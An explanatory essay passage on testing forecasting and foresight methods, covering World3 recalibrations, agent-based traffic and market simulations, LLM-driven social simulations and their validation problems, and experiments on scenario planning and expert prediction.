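The two leading runs barely differ before 2020, so their scores don't help in choosing between a collapse and a moderate decline. Some points also depended on narrow margins. The high-technology run got the point for human welfare because its rate of change was 40% off, within the limit, while the doubled-resources run was 62% off. Herrington warns that a year or two of new data could change such results.

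The stabilised run assumes that the world changed its policies and priorities in 2002. This did not happen, yet most of the run's values were still within 20% of the data. A close match in levels is therefore weak support for the other runs too.

Food per person was the clearest mismatch. In the latest five-year interval, all four runs moved in the opposite direction to the data. Herrington notes that a small change in the data can inflate the percentage error in a rate of change, but this doesn't explain the wrong direction.

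In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues recalibrated the model by having a computer vary 35 selected parameters one at a time, keeping each change that brought the model closer to about 50 years of data. The total error was 18% lower than in the standard run. Industrial output and pollution fitted much better, but food and resources fitted slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled.

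Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to about 116. When a computer adjusts parameters only to reduce the error, it may set one to a wrong value that offsets a mistake elsewhere in the model.

Nebel and colleagues also measured the error of the two older runs that end in collapse, which was 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for the run with doubled resources. The data therefore hardly distinguish collapse caused by resource depletion from collapse caused by pollution, much as five years of traffic counts did not distinguish the two motorway models. This matters for policy because saving resources and cutting pollution may require different measures.

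When Nebel and colleagues started the parameter search from different values, they got different parameters with errors of similar size. All of these runs showed overshoot and collapse, so the pattern doesn't depend on one set of parameters. But every run used the same equations, and the researchers calibrated the model on the whole period, which left no later data for validation. They could, for instance, have calibrated it on data up to 1995 and compared its forecasts for the next 25 years with both the real figures and a simple extension of past trends.

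### Forecasts with dates

The World3 team has always said that its runs illustrate how the system behaves and are not predictions. But *The Limits to Growth* (1972) claimed that without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", a claim nobody can check until 2072.

The 1992 baseline is easier to check because Nordhaus recorded its dates. In that baseline, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial production per person peaks around 2010, then falls by about 4% a year. Population grows until around 2035. Herrington says the turning points in all the team's graphs come after 2000, which conflicts with Nordhaus's date for food.

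Nobody seems to have scored this baseline systematically, but the later studies allow a rough assessment. The United Nations food figures that Herrington used were still rising in the 2010s, so the projected fall in food production hasn't happened. Nebel and colleagues found in 2023 that growth in industrial production had slowed but that production had not yet reached a turning point, about 13 years after the baseline's projected peak. The baseline was too pessimistic on both counts, and its date for the population peak can't yet be checked.

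Recalibration can hide misses like these. A model refitted to new data matches the years its earlier version got wrong, so readers may credit it with a better record than it has. A fair assessment would keep each version's dates and score them separately.

In the recalibrated model from 2023, resource depletion causes a collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable, partly because the data on resources and pollution are poor. To make the projection properly testable, they would need to specify how far a particular measure, such as the index of industrial production, has to fall by 2030.

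## How agent-based simulation produces collective effects

The system dynamics model of the motorway represents rush-hour traffic as a single quantity, so a planner can't see which drivers change their habits. In an agent-based simulation, the analyst programs many separate decision-makers, and their choices together produce the traffic.

The agents in a road simulation might be commuters, each with a home, a workplace and an income. Each agent follows a decision rule, such as "take the train if it was faster than driving last week". The agents act in an environment, here the roads and the train timetable. Agents interact when one agent's choice changes conditions for the others, as when an extra car slows the cars behind it.

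Most rules include some chance, so the analyst runs the simulation many times. If each of 4,000 drivers has a one-in-ten chance of reconsidering their route on a given day, about 400 will, with a standard deviation of 19. With only 40 drivers, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2, so single runs differ much more relative to the average. Chance can also matter in a large population if small early differences grow. Suppose the train company cuts its services in some runs and keeps them in others, with an equal number of each. The average traffic across all the runs would then be a level that occurs in none of them.

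### A new road that makes every trip longer

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow down all its drivers. A small simulation reproduces the effect. In it, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city every morning by one of two routes.

| Route | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| North | (drivers on the link)/100 minutes | 45 minutes |
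| South | 45 minutes | (drivers on the link)/100 minutes |

The decision rule is that drivers check how long each route took yesterday and switch if another one was faster. With 2,000 drivers on each route, both take 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody switches.

The department then opens a connecting link from the middle of the north route to the middle of the south route. It is free and takes no time to cross. Drivers can now use the first link of the north route and the second link of the south route, avoiding both 45-minute links. At the previous day's traffic levels, this shortcut would take 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so all 4,000 drivers switch to it. Each of its two busy links now takes 40 minutes, and the trip takes 80 minutes.

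No driver gains by switching back. Someone who returns to the north route still spends 40 minutes on its first link and then 45 on the second, or 85 in total, and the south route takes just as long. With only 4,000 drivers, a busy link can never take more than 40 minutes, so the shortcut is at least five minutes faster than either old route, whatever the other drivers do. If everyone agreed to avoid it, they would each save 15 minutes, but then any one driver could get to work in about 40 minutes by breaking the agreement.

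The shortcut makes trips longer because each driver who takes it adds to the queue on two busy links instead of one, and other people bear nearly all of that delay. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, an extra road can lengthen the average trip by at most a third once drivers have settled into their routes. Here the increase is 23%.

Traffic has improved in some cities after they closed a road. For example, traffic around Seoul sped up when the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, although we can't tell from one case whether Braess's mechanism was the reason.

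### What the average trip hides

Real drivers don't all change their route overnight, so in the next table one driver in ten, chosen at random, reconsiders each day. The figures are from a typical run, with trip times in minutes.

| Days after opening | Drivers on the shortcut | Shortcut trip | Old-route trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 1 | 400 | 44.0 | 67.0 | 64.7 |
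| 5 | 1,638 | 56.4 | 73.2 | 66.3 |
| 10 | 2,605 | 66.1 | 78.0 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 3,514 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 76.0 |
| 40 | 3,941 | 79.4 | 84.7 | 79.5 |

On the fifth day, the average trip is only about a minute longer than before the link opened. But drivers on the shortcut are saving almost nine minutes, while those still on the old routes are losing eight. If the department surveyed users of the new link that week, it would probably hear that the scheme was a success. By the tenth day, even the shortcut is slower than the old routes used to be. Drivers keep switching to it because it is still 12 minutes faster than their current routes.

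A system dynamics model could produce the same average, but the modeller would first have to know that the link makes traffic worse and write an equation for it. In the simulation, the modeller writes only the travel times and the drivers' rule. The main reason to use agents when looking for indirect effects is that the simulation may produce a result nobody on the team expected.

### Different rules can fit the same data

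The result can depend heavily on the decision rule. Suppose every driver reconsiders every day, as in the first version, but 2,001 start on the north route and 1,999 on the south. The south route is a fraction of a minute faster, so the next day everyone takes it, and the trip takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The empty north route would have taken 45, so everyone switches to it the day after, and that trip also takes 85 minutes. The drivers keep switching back and forth until the shortcut opens and cuts their trip to 80 minutes.

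| Who reconsiders each day | Before the link opens | While it is open | After the department closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver in ten | About 65 minutes | 80 minutes | About 65 minutes |
| Every driver | 85 minutes | 80 minutes | 85 minutes |

If the department had data only from after drivers had settled on the shortcut, both rules would fit it perfectly. Yet closing the link would shorten trips by 15 minutes under the first rule and lengthen them by five under the second. The second rule is easy to reject because 4,000 people don't all change route together every morning. Realistic models may contain dozens of rules, and the wrong ones are usually harder to spot.

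This is the method's main weakness. System dynamics has the same weakness, as with the two motorway models that nearly matched for five years and then diverged. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods divide because of households' preferences about their neighbours. Critics object that the model ignores other causes, such as redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in certain areas. A government that wants to reduce segregation needs to know which cause is at work, because changing lending rules won't help much if the cause is preference.

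Trying out alternative rules helps, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten uncertain parameters with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Running each combination 100 times to average out random variation takes nearly six million runs.

### The Nasdaq model

Forecasts made before an event are a better test. In one of the few well-documented cases, the Nasdaq stock exchange began reducing its tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent in March 2001. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a simulation that the company BiosGroup had built to explore the likely effects.

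The agents were investors and market makers, the dealers who quote prices at which they will buy and sell. They traded a single share whose underlying value moved at random. Investors knew this value only imprecisely. Some traded when the price seemed too high or too low, and others followed recent price movements. Some agents learned by trial and error, and when an agent went bankrupt, the simulation introduced another with a strategy chosen by evolutionary selection. The team could therefore look for strategies that real traders had not yet discovered, which is valuable for testing any new rule because people will look for ways to exploit it.

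The team calibrated the model with confidential Nasdaq records that identified the market makers behind each trade. Outkin's summary gives six main predictions.

| Prediction | Outcome according to Outkin |
|---|---|
| Prices will be worse at reflecting underlying value | Strong but indirect evidence for this |
| Trading volume will rise, possibly by 15% to 600% | None given |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Strong signs that some types of investor did not benefit |
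| Market makers' strategies will shift abruptly | Clear support |
| Spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, may cluster more at certain values | Nasdaq's economists found significant clustering of quotes |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | Nasdaq's economists found more traders stepping in ahead of customers' orders |

Outkin concludes that the available data strongly supported most of the model's six predictions. *Validation*, a chapter of Darley and Outkin's (2007) book about the model, compares all six with the results.

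This is a real success, though a smaller one than it appears from the list. The range for trading volume is so wide that almost any large increase would fit. Three of the other predictions are only that something "may" happen. In the simulation, the effect on investors' wealth was not statistically significant. Market makers' strategies had already shifted abruptly in 1997, when Nasdaq cut the tick from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. Outkin also helped build the model he was judging.

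The prediction about parasitic strategies is more impressive because it describes a specific behaviour that someone could look for. But an experienced trader might have reached it with simple arithmetic. To get ahead of a customer offering $20 for a share, a trader previously had to offer at least 6.25 cents more, and after the change only one cent more. Nobody seems to have asked traders for their predictions in advance, so it is hard to know how much the simulation added.

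The US Securities and Exchange Commission's later Tick Size Pilot Program could provide a cleaner test of agent-based models. The pilot widened the tick for some smaller companies' shares and left similar shares unchanged, so researchers could check a model's predictions against the difference between the two groups. *An application of agent-based modeling to market structure policy* (Collver, 2017) used the pilot to show that such models could inform decisions about market rules.

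### Forecasting whole economies

Poledna, Miess and colleagues simulated the Austrian economy in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023). The 2024 review *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* describes their model as the most influential of its kind so far and as a one-to-one scale representation of the economy. A model Bergmann published in 1974 matched American economic statistics for 1967 to 1970, but decades passed before many economists connected such models to real data.

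Poledna and colleagues compared their agent-based model's forecasts with those of two standard methods. Vector autoregression extrapolates from past statistical relationships between quantities such as output and inflation. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which many central banks use, assume that households and firms plan ahead. The agent-based model's forecasts were competitive with both on data they had not used to fit it.

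This is proper validation, but it is easier than forecasting the future. The economists had already lived through the period they tested the model on, so they could have favoured designs that suited it. Matching a statistical extrapolation is also weak evidence that a model can catch surprising effects, since an extrapolation will usually miss them. The team also used its model to forecast the effects of Austria's pandemic lockdowns. Comparing that forecast with what later happened in each industry would better show how useful the model is for planning.

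*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) compares the earlier model's forecasts for Austria from 2015 to early 2018 with those of a successor that covers 38 countries. Each forecast was the average of 1,000 runs. The successor predicted household consumption well, but neither model predicted investment well. A model of Italy in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) forecast only about as well as basic econometric models.

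These misses come from tests on past data. Failed forecasts that modellers published before the event are hard to find, perhaps because few people have a reason to write them up. The Nasdaq result may therefore be better than typical.

The Austrian work also gives a real example of different rules fitting the same data. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) presents DEPLOYERS, a much simpler model of Austria than Poledna and colleagues' model. Both models use the same method for turning labour, capital and materials into products, and the same input–output table, which records how much each of 64 industries buys from the others. But their agents behave quite differently. In DEPLOYERS, for example, new firms appear, compete and fail. DEPLOYERS produced competitive forecasts, although Poledna and colleagues' model needed about 183,000 times as much computation, measured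 as agents multiplied by steps.

The paper concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from the table and much less from the agents' behaviour. The evidence is narrow, covering two models of one small country, and the same paper introduces the simpler model. If the conclusion is right, a good forecast of national output doesn't show that a model has captured how people behave. A government that wants to know how firms would respond to a new tax should therefore ask for a test of how accurately the model represents firms' behaviour.

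### Agents driven by language models

Since 2023, many researchers have replaced hand-written decision rules with large language models (LLMs). The researcher describes a person to the LLM, which generates what that person does or says next. For example, a road department could describe a nurse who lives near the motorway and starts work at seven, and ask how she would travel after the widening.

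Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that LLMs are attractive because they can generate an agent's behaviour from a description in ordinary language. Researchers used to program every social tendency by hand, such as how an agent decides to cooperate and what it remembers. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, describes the promise as a laboratory without recruitment costs. He cites earlier projects, including agents that formed relationships and planned parties, agents that reproduced the survey answers of a thousand interviewed people, and policy experiments with tens of thousands of simulated city residents.

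LLM agents also reproduce some known social patterns. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists several from earlier studies, including echo chambers and the friendship paradox, which is that people on average have fewer friends than their friends do. It also notes that LLM agents have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour and that their content lacks variety. This could bias a forecast of public reaction to an unpopular road scheme, which may draw a lot of anger.

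Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used LLM-based agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main method. Often the researchers, paid online workers or another LLM judged whether the agents' behaviour looked believable. LLMs write fluently, so their agents can pass this test even when real people would act differently.

Some studies did compare their simulations with real data, but often tested the wrong thing. A researcher might want to know how a change to a social media platform affects arguments between its users, but check only whether the simulated posts resemble real ones in style. Larooij and Törnberg argue that the test should cover when and how users react to one another, because the effect of the change depends on that. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes influenced later votes more strongly among the agents than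 they do among people.

LLMs also add problems that older models didn't have. Nobody can fully trace why an LLM made a particular choice, and the model may turn a description of a person into a stereotype. Its training data probably includes the social science that the simulation is supposed to test, so an apparently spontaneous pattern may only repeat published findings, a problem known as data leakage. LLM simulations are also expensive to run. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of the review, Larooij and Törnberg reported that most of the studies relied on a single run, and that none had varied its assumptions enough to show which ones mattered.

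Larooij and Törnberg are somewhat more favourable in the published version. They see progress in the fact that roughly half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, whereas older agent-based work often relied on informal arguments. They also accept that LLM agents might let researchers study things that simple rules leave out, such as the stories people tell about their society.

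### Replies and new tests

Few of the replies dispute the criticism. Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025), in *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, warn other simulation researchers about LLM agents but also see productive uses for them. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) responds to the criticism by comparing simulated users' comments with the behaviour of actual users, which is a clearly better test than asking whether the comments seem plausible.

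*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that convincing agents don't validate a simulation. An LLM might imitate each commuter well on an ordinary day, but the department wants to know what will happen after it changes the road. The reliability of that prediction depends on whether the simulated commuters respond to the change, and to one another, for the same reasons as real ones.

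Ye and colleagues tested whether changes that shouldn't matter affect the results. Their agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers changed only the layout of the agents' descriptions, for example from prose to a table, and kept the content the same. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, this changed the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, with 30 runs for each layout. The same change shifted the rate by one point in another company's model, so a test with only one layout and one model would not have revealed how much the effect of layout can vary.

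Bin Tareaf compared 12 models with published results from experiments on people. In one game, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pool, so a player who contributes one point loses 0.6 points overall, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. People typically start by giving about half their points and give much less by the tenth round.

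| Player | Share given in round 1 | Share given in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People (benchmark) | 50% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% |
| Simple rule-based agent | 48% | 7% |

Eight of the 11 models with enough data matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start. The rule-based agent, which cooperates as long as others do, followed the human pattern much better. This result casts doubt on the claim that LLMs make agents more realistic. It matters especially for foresight because indirect effects depend on how people respond to one another over time.

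To test for data leakage, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in familiar games so that the well-known result was no longer the profitable one. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the second player got 40 points for rejecting, so it made sense to refuse anything lower. Of the 12 models, only the one trained specifically for reasoning set its limit correctly. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3 32B began rejecting offers of up to 30 points but still accepted 33 and 37, which is close to how people play the ordinary game.

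The results on layout were less worrying than Ye and colleagues' most extreme case. Presenting the same information differently had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. But some of those effects were very large. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and stronger models may do better. The success of the one reasoning model is weak evidence for this, since it is only one model. Ye and colleagues' result with GPT-5.2 suggests that greater ability alone doesn't remove the sensitivity to layout. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found another weakness when it compared how LLMs and human participants changed their minds. Bin Tareaf concludes that these simulations can currently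 support only exploratory claims. A department could still use them to suggest effects for its staff to investigate.

Data leakage is a particular risk for road schemes, since LLMs' training data almost certainly covers induced travel and Braess's paradox. A department could check for it by changing the numbers in the Braess network. If the two 45-minute links took 15 minutes instead, each old route would take 20 + 15 = 35 minutes and the route using the shortcut would take 40, so sensible drivers would ignore the shortcut. If the simulated commuters crowded onto it anyway, the department would know that they were repeating a famous example instead of responding to the travel times they were given.

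## Tests of whether structured foresight improves judgement

Few evaluations of the individual techniques compared predictions with later events, and hardly any checked what people could have predicted without help. One study design could do both for a futures wheel, a loop diagram or a simulation.

### What a fair test would involve

Researchers could test a foresight technique on a road scheme that opened fifteen years ago in a city the participants don't know. They would assign planners to groups at random and give them only the documents that the scheme's own planners had before construction began. Half the groups would use the technique, and the other half would discuss the plan however they liked for the same length of time. Each group would write specific predictions, and assessors who didn't know which groups had used the technique would compare the predictions with what happened.

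Suppose the scheme had ten important indirect effects, and the average group did as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Unaided groups | Futures wheel groups |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 12 | 30 |
| Hits | 4 | 6 |
| Misses | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 8 | 24 |

The wheel groups catch two more effects but raise 16 more false alarms, so the wheel is worth using only if catching one effect is worth more than the effort of looking into eight false alarms. The wheel groups may have caught more effects only because they had to write more predictions. A third set of groups, told to write 30 predictions without a technique, would show whether the rings themselves help.

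Counting hits and false alarms doesn't distinguish confident predictions from tentative ones. To do that, researchers could ask every group for the probability of each effect on a common list and calculate a Brier score. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes this as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the train company never cuts its services, a group that gave cuts a 10% chance scores 0.01, and one that gave them a 90% chance scores 0.81. The list has to be the same for every group because a group could otherwise improve its average by adding safe predictions.

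The test would also need many people. Suppose the number of hits varies between groups with a standard deviation of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting one extra hit, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/1)² ≈ 36 groups in each condition.

With four people in a group, two conditions would take 288 planners, and the result would still cover only one road.

### Why nobody has run it

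Most research projects are too short for researchers to see how a new plan turns out. Foresight work usually looks more than five years ahead, according to BetterEvaluation's guide *Foresight evaluation*.

Testing a technique on an old plan avoids waiting for the consequences to appear, but hindsight can bias the test. Researchers who know how a plan turned out may choose it because it produced a surprise that their technique would have caught, or write a briefing that makes the surprise easier to see. They could reduce this problem by picking plans at random from an old register and having someone else write the briefings.

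Hindsight also affects which effects people list as real. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert predictions in the 1980s, when American liberals and conservatives were arguing about the future of the Soviet Union. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms, yet both could explain them afterwards. Conservatives said that Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said that the Soviet economy would have failed anyway. Each explanation depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions.

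If congestion returns after a road is widened, the transport department can likewise blame population growth while its critics blame the new lane. To tell whether the widening caused the congestion, assessors would need to compare the city with similar ones that did not widen their roads.

Old plans are also a biased test because some predictions are self-defeating, as Merton described. Problems that planners foresaw and prevented don't appear in the record, so a disproportionate number of the recorded effects are ones that people missed or ignored at the time. A technique that scores badly on old plans might do better on a typical plan.

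Even clear results may not persuade people whose forecasts were wrong. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two common defences: that the event almost happened, and that it will happen eventually. Giving the forecast a deadline rules out the second defence. The first is harder to rule out because it is sometimes true, and only a record of many forecasts can show whether someone uses it too often.

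### Experiments on scenario planning

In scenario planning, a group writes several stories about how the future might develop and considers how its strategy would fare in each. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, compared the lists of methods in three handbooks from 1978, 1997 and 2009. Six methods appeared in all three, including cross-impact analysis and simulation modelling, but he thinks most futurists now widely use only scenarios. Evidence about scenario planning is therefore relevant to what practitioners do, even though scenarios are less systematic than a matrix or a model.

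There is little evidence on whether structured foresight improves judgement. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) note that there are at least 23 ways of creating scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. They consider an experiment strongest when researchers select participants at random from the population it is meant to represent, then randomly assign them to use the method or not. They think no study of scenario planning has done both.

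Two of the better-known tests of structured foresight used students. Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group, and measured their biases and the quality of their decisions. However, students may not respond like executives, and the exercise lacked many of the connected factors in a real strategic decision. Schoemaker (1993), the most cited study, asked MBA students about matters such as the number of medals won at a coming Olympics. It did not assign the students at random, so the groups might have differed from the start.

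Many people in the field doubt that experiments are a suitable way to test foresight techniques. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how an organisation behaves. A scenario exercise also involves many steps and conversations, so testing one step might miss the effect of the whole exercise.

Derbyshire and colleagues reply with a comparison to medicine. A disease may have social and biological causes, and a combination of treatments may work better than any one of them, but doctors still test each treatment separately before testing the combination. Derbyshire and colleagues also expect results to vary between organisations, but say a real effect should show up more often than not. They propose running an experiment during a real company's scenario exercise and repeating it at several others.

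This is a good answer to Mintzberg, but the proposed experiments would not show whether foresight helps managers find second- and third-order consequences. Derbyshire and colleagues judge scenario planning by whether it changes how managers think and makes them recognise how uncertain the future is. But a manager who leaves a workshop less certain may have been right to be confident before. To find out, researchers would have to record the managers' forecasts and compare them with what happens, or use a past case with a known outcome.

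### Tests in intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are procedures for setting out assumptions, evidence and alternative explanations. In a 2016 study for RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the American agencies did not systematically evaluate these techniques. They also reviewed a small number of intelligence reports and found that those using the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. Schreier similarly found that people list more distant consequences when they use a wheel, but neither result shows how many of the additional possibilities were real.

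*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports an experiment that measured the accuracy of 50 analysts on a probability problem with a known correct answer. Half of them used analysis of competing hypotheses, which they had just learned, and the others used no particular method. Heuer, who led the CIA's work on cross-impact analysis, developed the technique. The analyst draws a table of hypotheses and evidence and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.

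Analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the control group's. The researchers then reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's estimates to obey the laws of probability and averaging them across analysts.

Participants judged which explanation was correct rather than tracing a plan's effects, so the result does not apply directly to foresight. It does show why a control group matters, since without one the technique's users might have seemed to benefit because they handled the evidence better. It also suggests that a road department should collect separate estimates from its staff and average them, which takes little effort whatever technique they use.

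### Rerunning a simulated history

In a simulated world, researchers can carry out a plan, then rerun the simulation without it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, used this idea in its FOCUS programme. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that there had been little research on how accurately people judge what would have happened under different circumstances, although organisations rely on such judgements whenever they draw lessons from a failure.

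Quartz describes the first round, in which four teams worked with four simulations, including an epidemic and the strategy game Civilization V. One team consisted of superforecasters, people who had scored in the top 2% for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over a year, 30 of them answered 100 questions. In one game, the Inca were the most powerful empire by turn 500, and the teams had to estimate how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had run the game many times with and without the river.

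The superforecasters considered indirect effects as well as direct ones. For example, losing the river would weaken the Inca, but rivals might then attack stronger empires instead. Before reading about the game in question, team member Ezra Karger looked at how often various outcomes occurred in general. He had 300 examples because the team had been allowed to run 50 games with six players each. Similarly, a road department can find out how traffic changed after other road widenings before it discusses its own.

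Quartz credits the superforecasters' success to this combination of general frequencies and details of the case. The comparison between teams can't establish that, because the teams differed in more than their methods. The control group were students training to be intelligence analysts, whereas the superforecasters had been selected for their accuracy. A third team, run by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, recruited members of the public but accepted only those who did well enough on intelligence and personality tests. Randomly assigning people from one pool to different methods would separate the effect of the methods from these differences. IARPA says that FOCUS involved hundreds of people and improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no scores.

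Karger later helped develop a similar test using Freeciv, a free game of the same kind. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the software copies a saved game at turn 60, makes one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold, and plays on. Lee and colleagues designed the test mainly for AI models, but ten people also tried it, answering 24 questions about cities, technologies and treasuries in two games. Their average forecast was about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues treat this only as a sign that people can do the task.

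The test currently compares each forecast with a single continuation of the game, which is a noisy measure. Suppose a change lowers the chance that a city falls from 50% to 40%. If researchers play one game with the change and one without, the city will fall only in the game without the change 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), which correctly suggests that the change helps the city. It will fall only in the game with the change 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), which suggests the opposite. In the remaining 50% of cases, the city will fall in both games or survive in both. Lee and colleagues suggest repeating each continuation many times, as the FOCUS researchers did.

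Researchers could use games such as Freeciv to run the full experiment on structured foresight, randomly assigning groups to draw a futures wheel, fill in a cross-impact matrix or work unaided. They would know the true effects within hours. Lee and colleagues warn that Freeciv is simplified and that its computer players follow fixed rules, so skill may not transfer to a world of people who adapt. A technique that worked in the game would therefore still need confirmation on real plans, but one that failed even in this simpler setting would be hard to recommend for a city.

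### Finding the questions worth asking

A forecast is useful only if it would change a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions worth forecasting by working backwards from an outcome, the reverse of a futures wheel. It used conditional trees, in which an expert names events that would make the outcome more or less likely and estimates by how much.

The method rates each question by its value of information, which is how much people expect the answer to change their beliefs. A simple version uses the road department's figures from the cross-impact example, where congestion has a 60% chance of returning. If the train company cuts services, which is 40% likely, the chance rises to 80%, and otherwise it falls to about 47%. The average change is

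0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 13.3 = 16 percentage points.

A toll, which is 20% likely, would move the estimate further, from 60% to 30%. But if there is no toll, the estimate rises only to 67.5%, so the average change is

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 12 percentage points.

The department would therefore expect to learn more from watching the trains, even though news of a toll would be more dramatic.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how it would change their view on extinction. The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.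 Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

The website questions were a fairly weak comparison, since people on forecasting websites often choose questions because they are interesting in themselves. Even the best interview question would resolve only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best website question. The study had only eight forecasters, and some of their estimates were snap judgements, so the factor of nine could easily change in a larger study.

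The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. A group that wrongly believed school closures cause traffic jams would give a high score to a question about schools. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether forecasters update as they expected when the first answers arrive in 2030, but that will test only the forecasters' consistency. The links in the team's trees, like the multipliers in the Aalto method, don't have to be causal, so they can't by themselves show what a plan would change.

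### Old predictions about the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues avoided the long wait for outcomes by using old predictions. They collected predictions made in the telephone's first decades about its social effects and compared them with what happened. Many concerned the indirect effects that foresight techniques look for, such as changes in where people live and work.

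Some early predictions about the telephone were very good. In 1878, when telephones mostly connected pairs of places, Alexander Graham Bell described a network that would link homes, shops and offices through central exchanges. Pool found that the better forecasters tended to combine technical knowledge with attention to who would pay for the device. Several ran telephone companies, so they could help make their predictions come true.

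Pool also found that the telephone had opposing effects. It helped businesses to move out of city centres, but it also made skyscrapers practical, because without it messengers would have filled the lifts. If a futures wheel had listed both "cities spread out" and "city centres grow denser", both entries would have been correct. This supports Glenn's view that contradictory entries can be useful.

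The study has no control group, and nobody knows how many predictions have been lost. People are more likely to preserve and quote a striking success than a dull mistake. The early forecasters also didn't use structured techniques, so the study is better evidence of which effects people can foresee than of whether a method would help.

### How detail inflates probabilities

Structured techniques have people spell out possibilities, which can itself distort judgement. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained how in a 1994 paper on support theory. In their account, people judge the probability of a hypothesis A against an alternative B by comparing the support, or weight of evidence, that comes to mind for each:

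P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing A in more detail brings more evidence to mind, so s(A) grows even though A means the same thing as before.

Suppose a manager at the road department judges the chance that the widening will cause a serious problem. The support is 30 for a problem and 70 for no problem, so the judged probability is 30%. A colleague then asks about particular problems, and the support is 20 for train cuts, 15 for falling school rolls and 15 for damage to local roads. The total support for a problem is now 50, so the judged probability rises to 50/(50 + 70), or about 42%, even though the manager has learned nothing new about the road.

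Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the overall estimate was 32% and the separate estimates added up to 53%.

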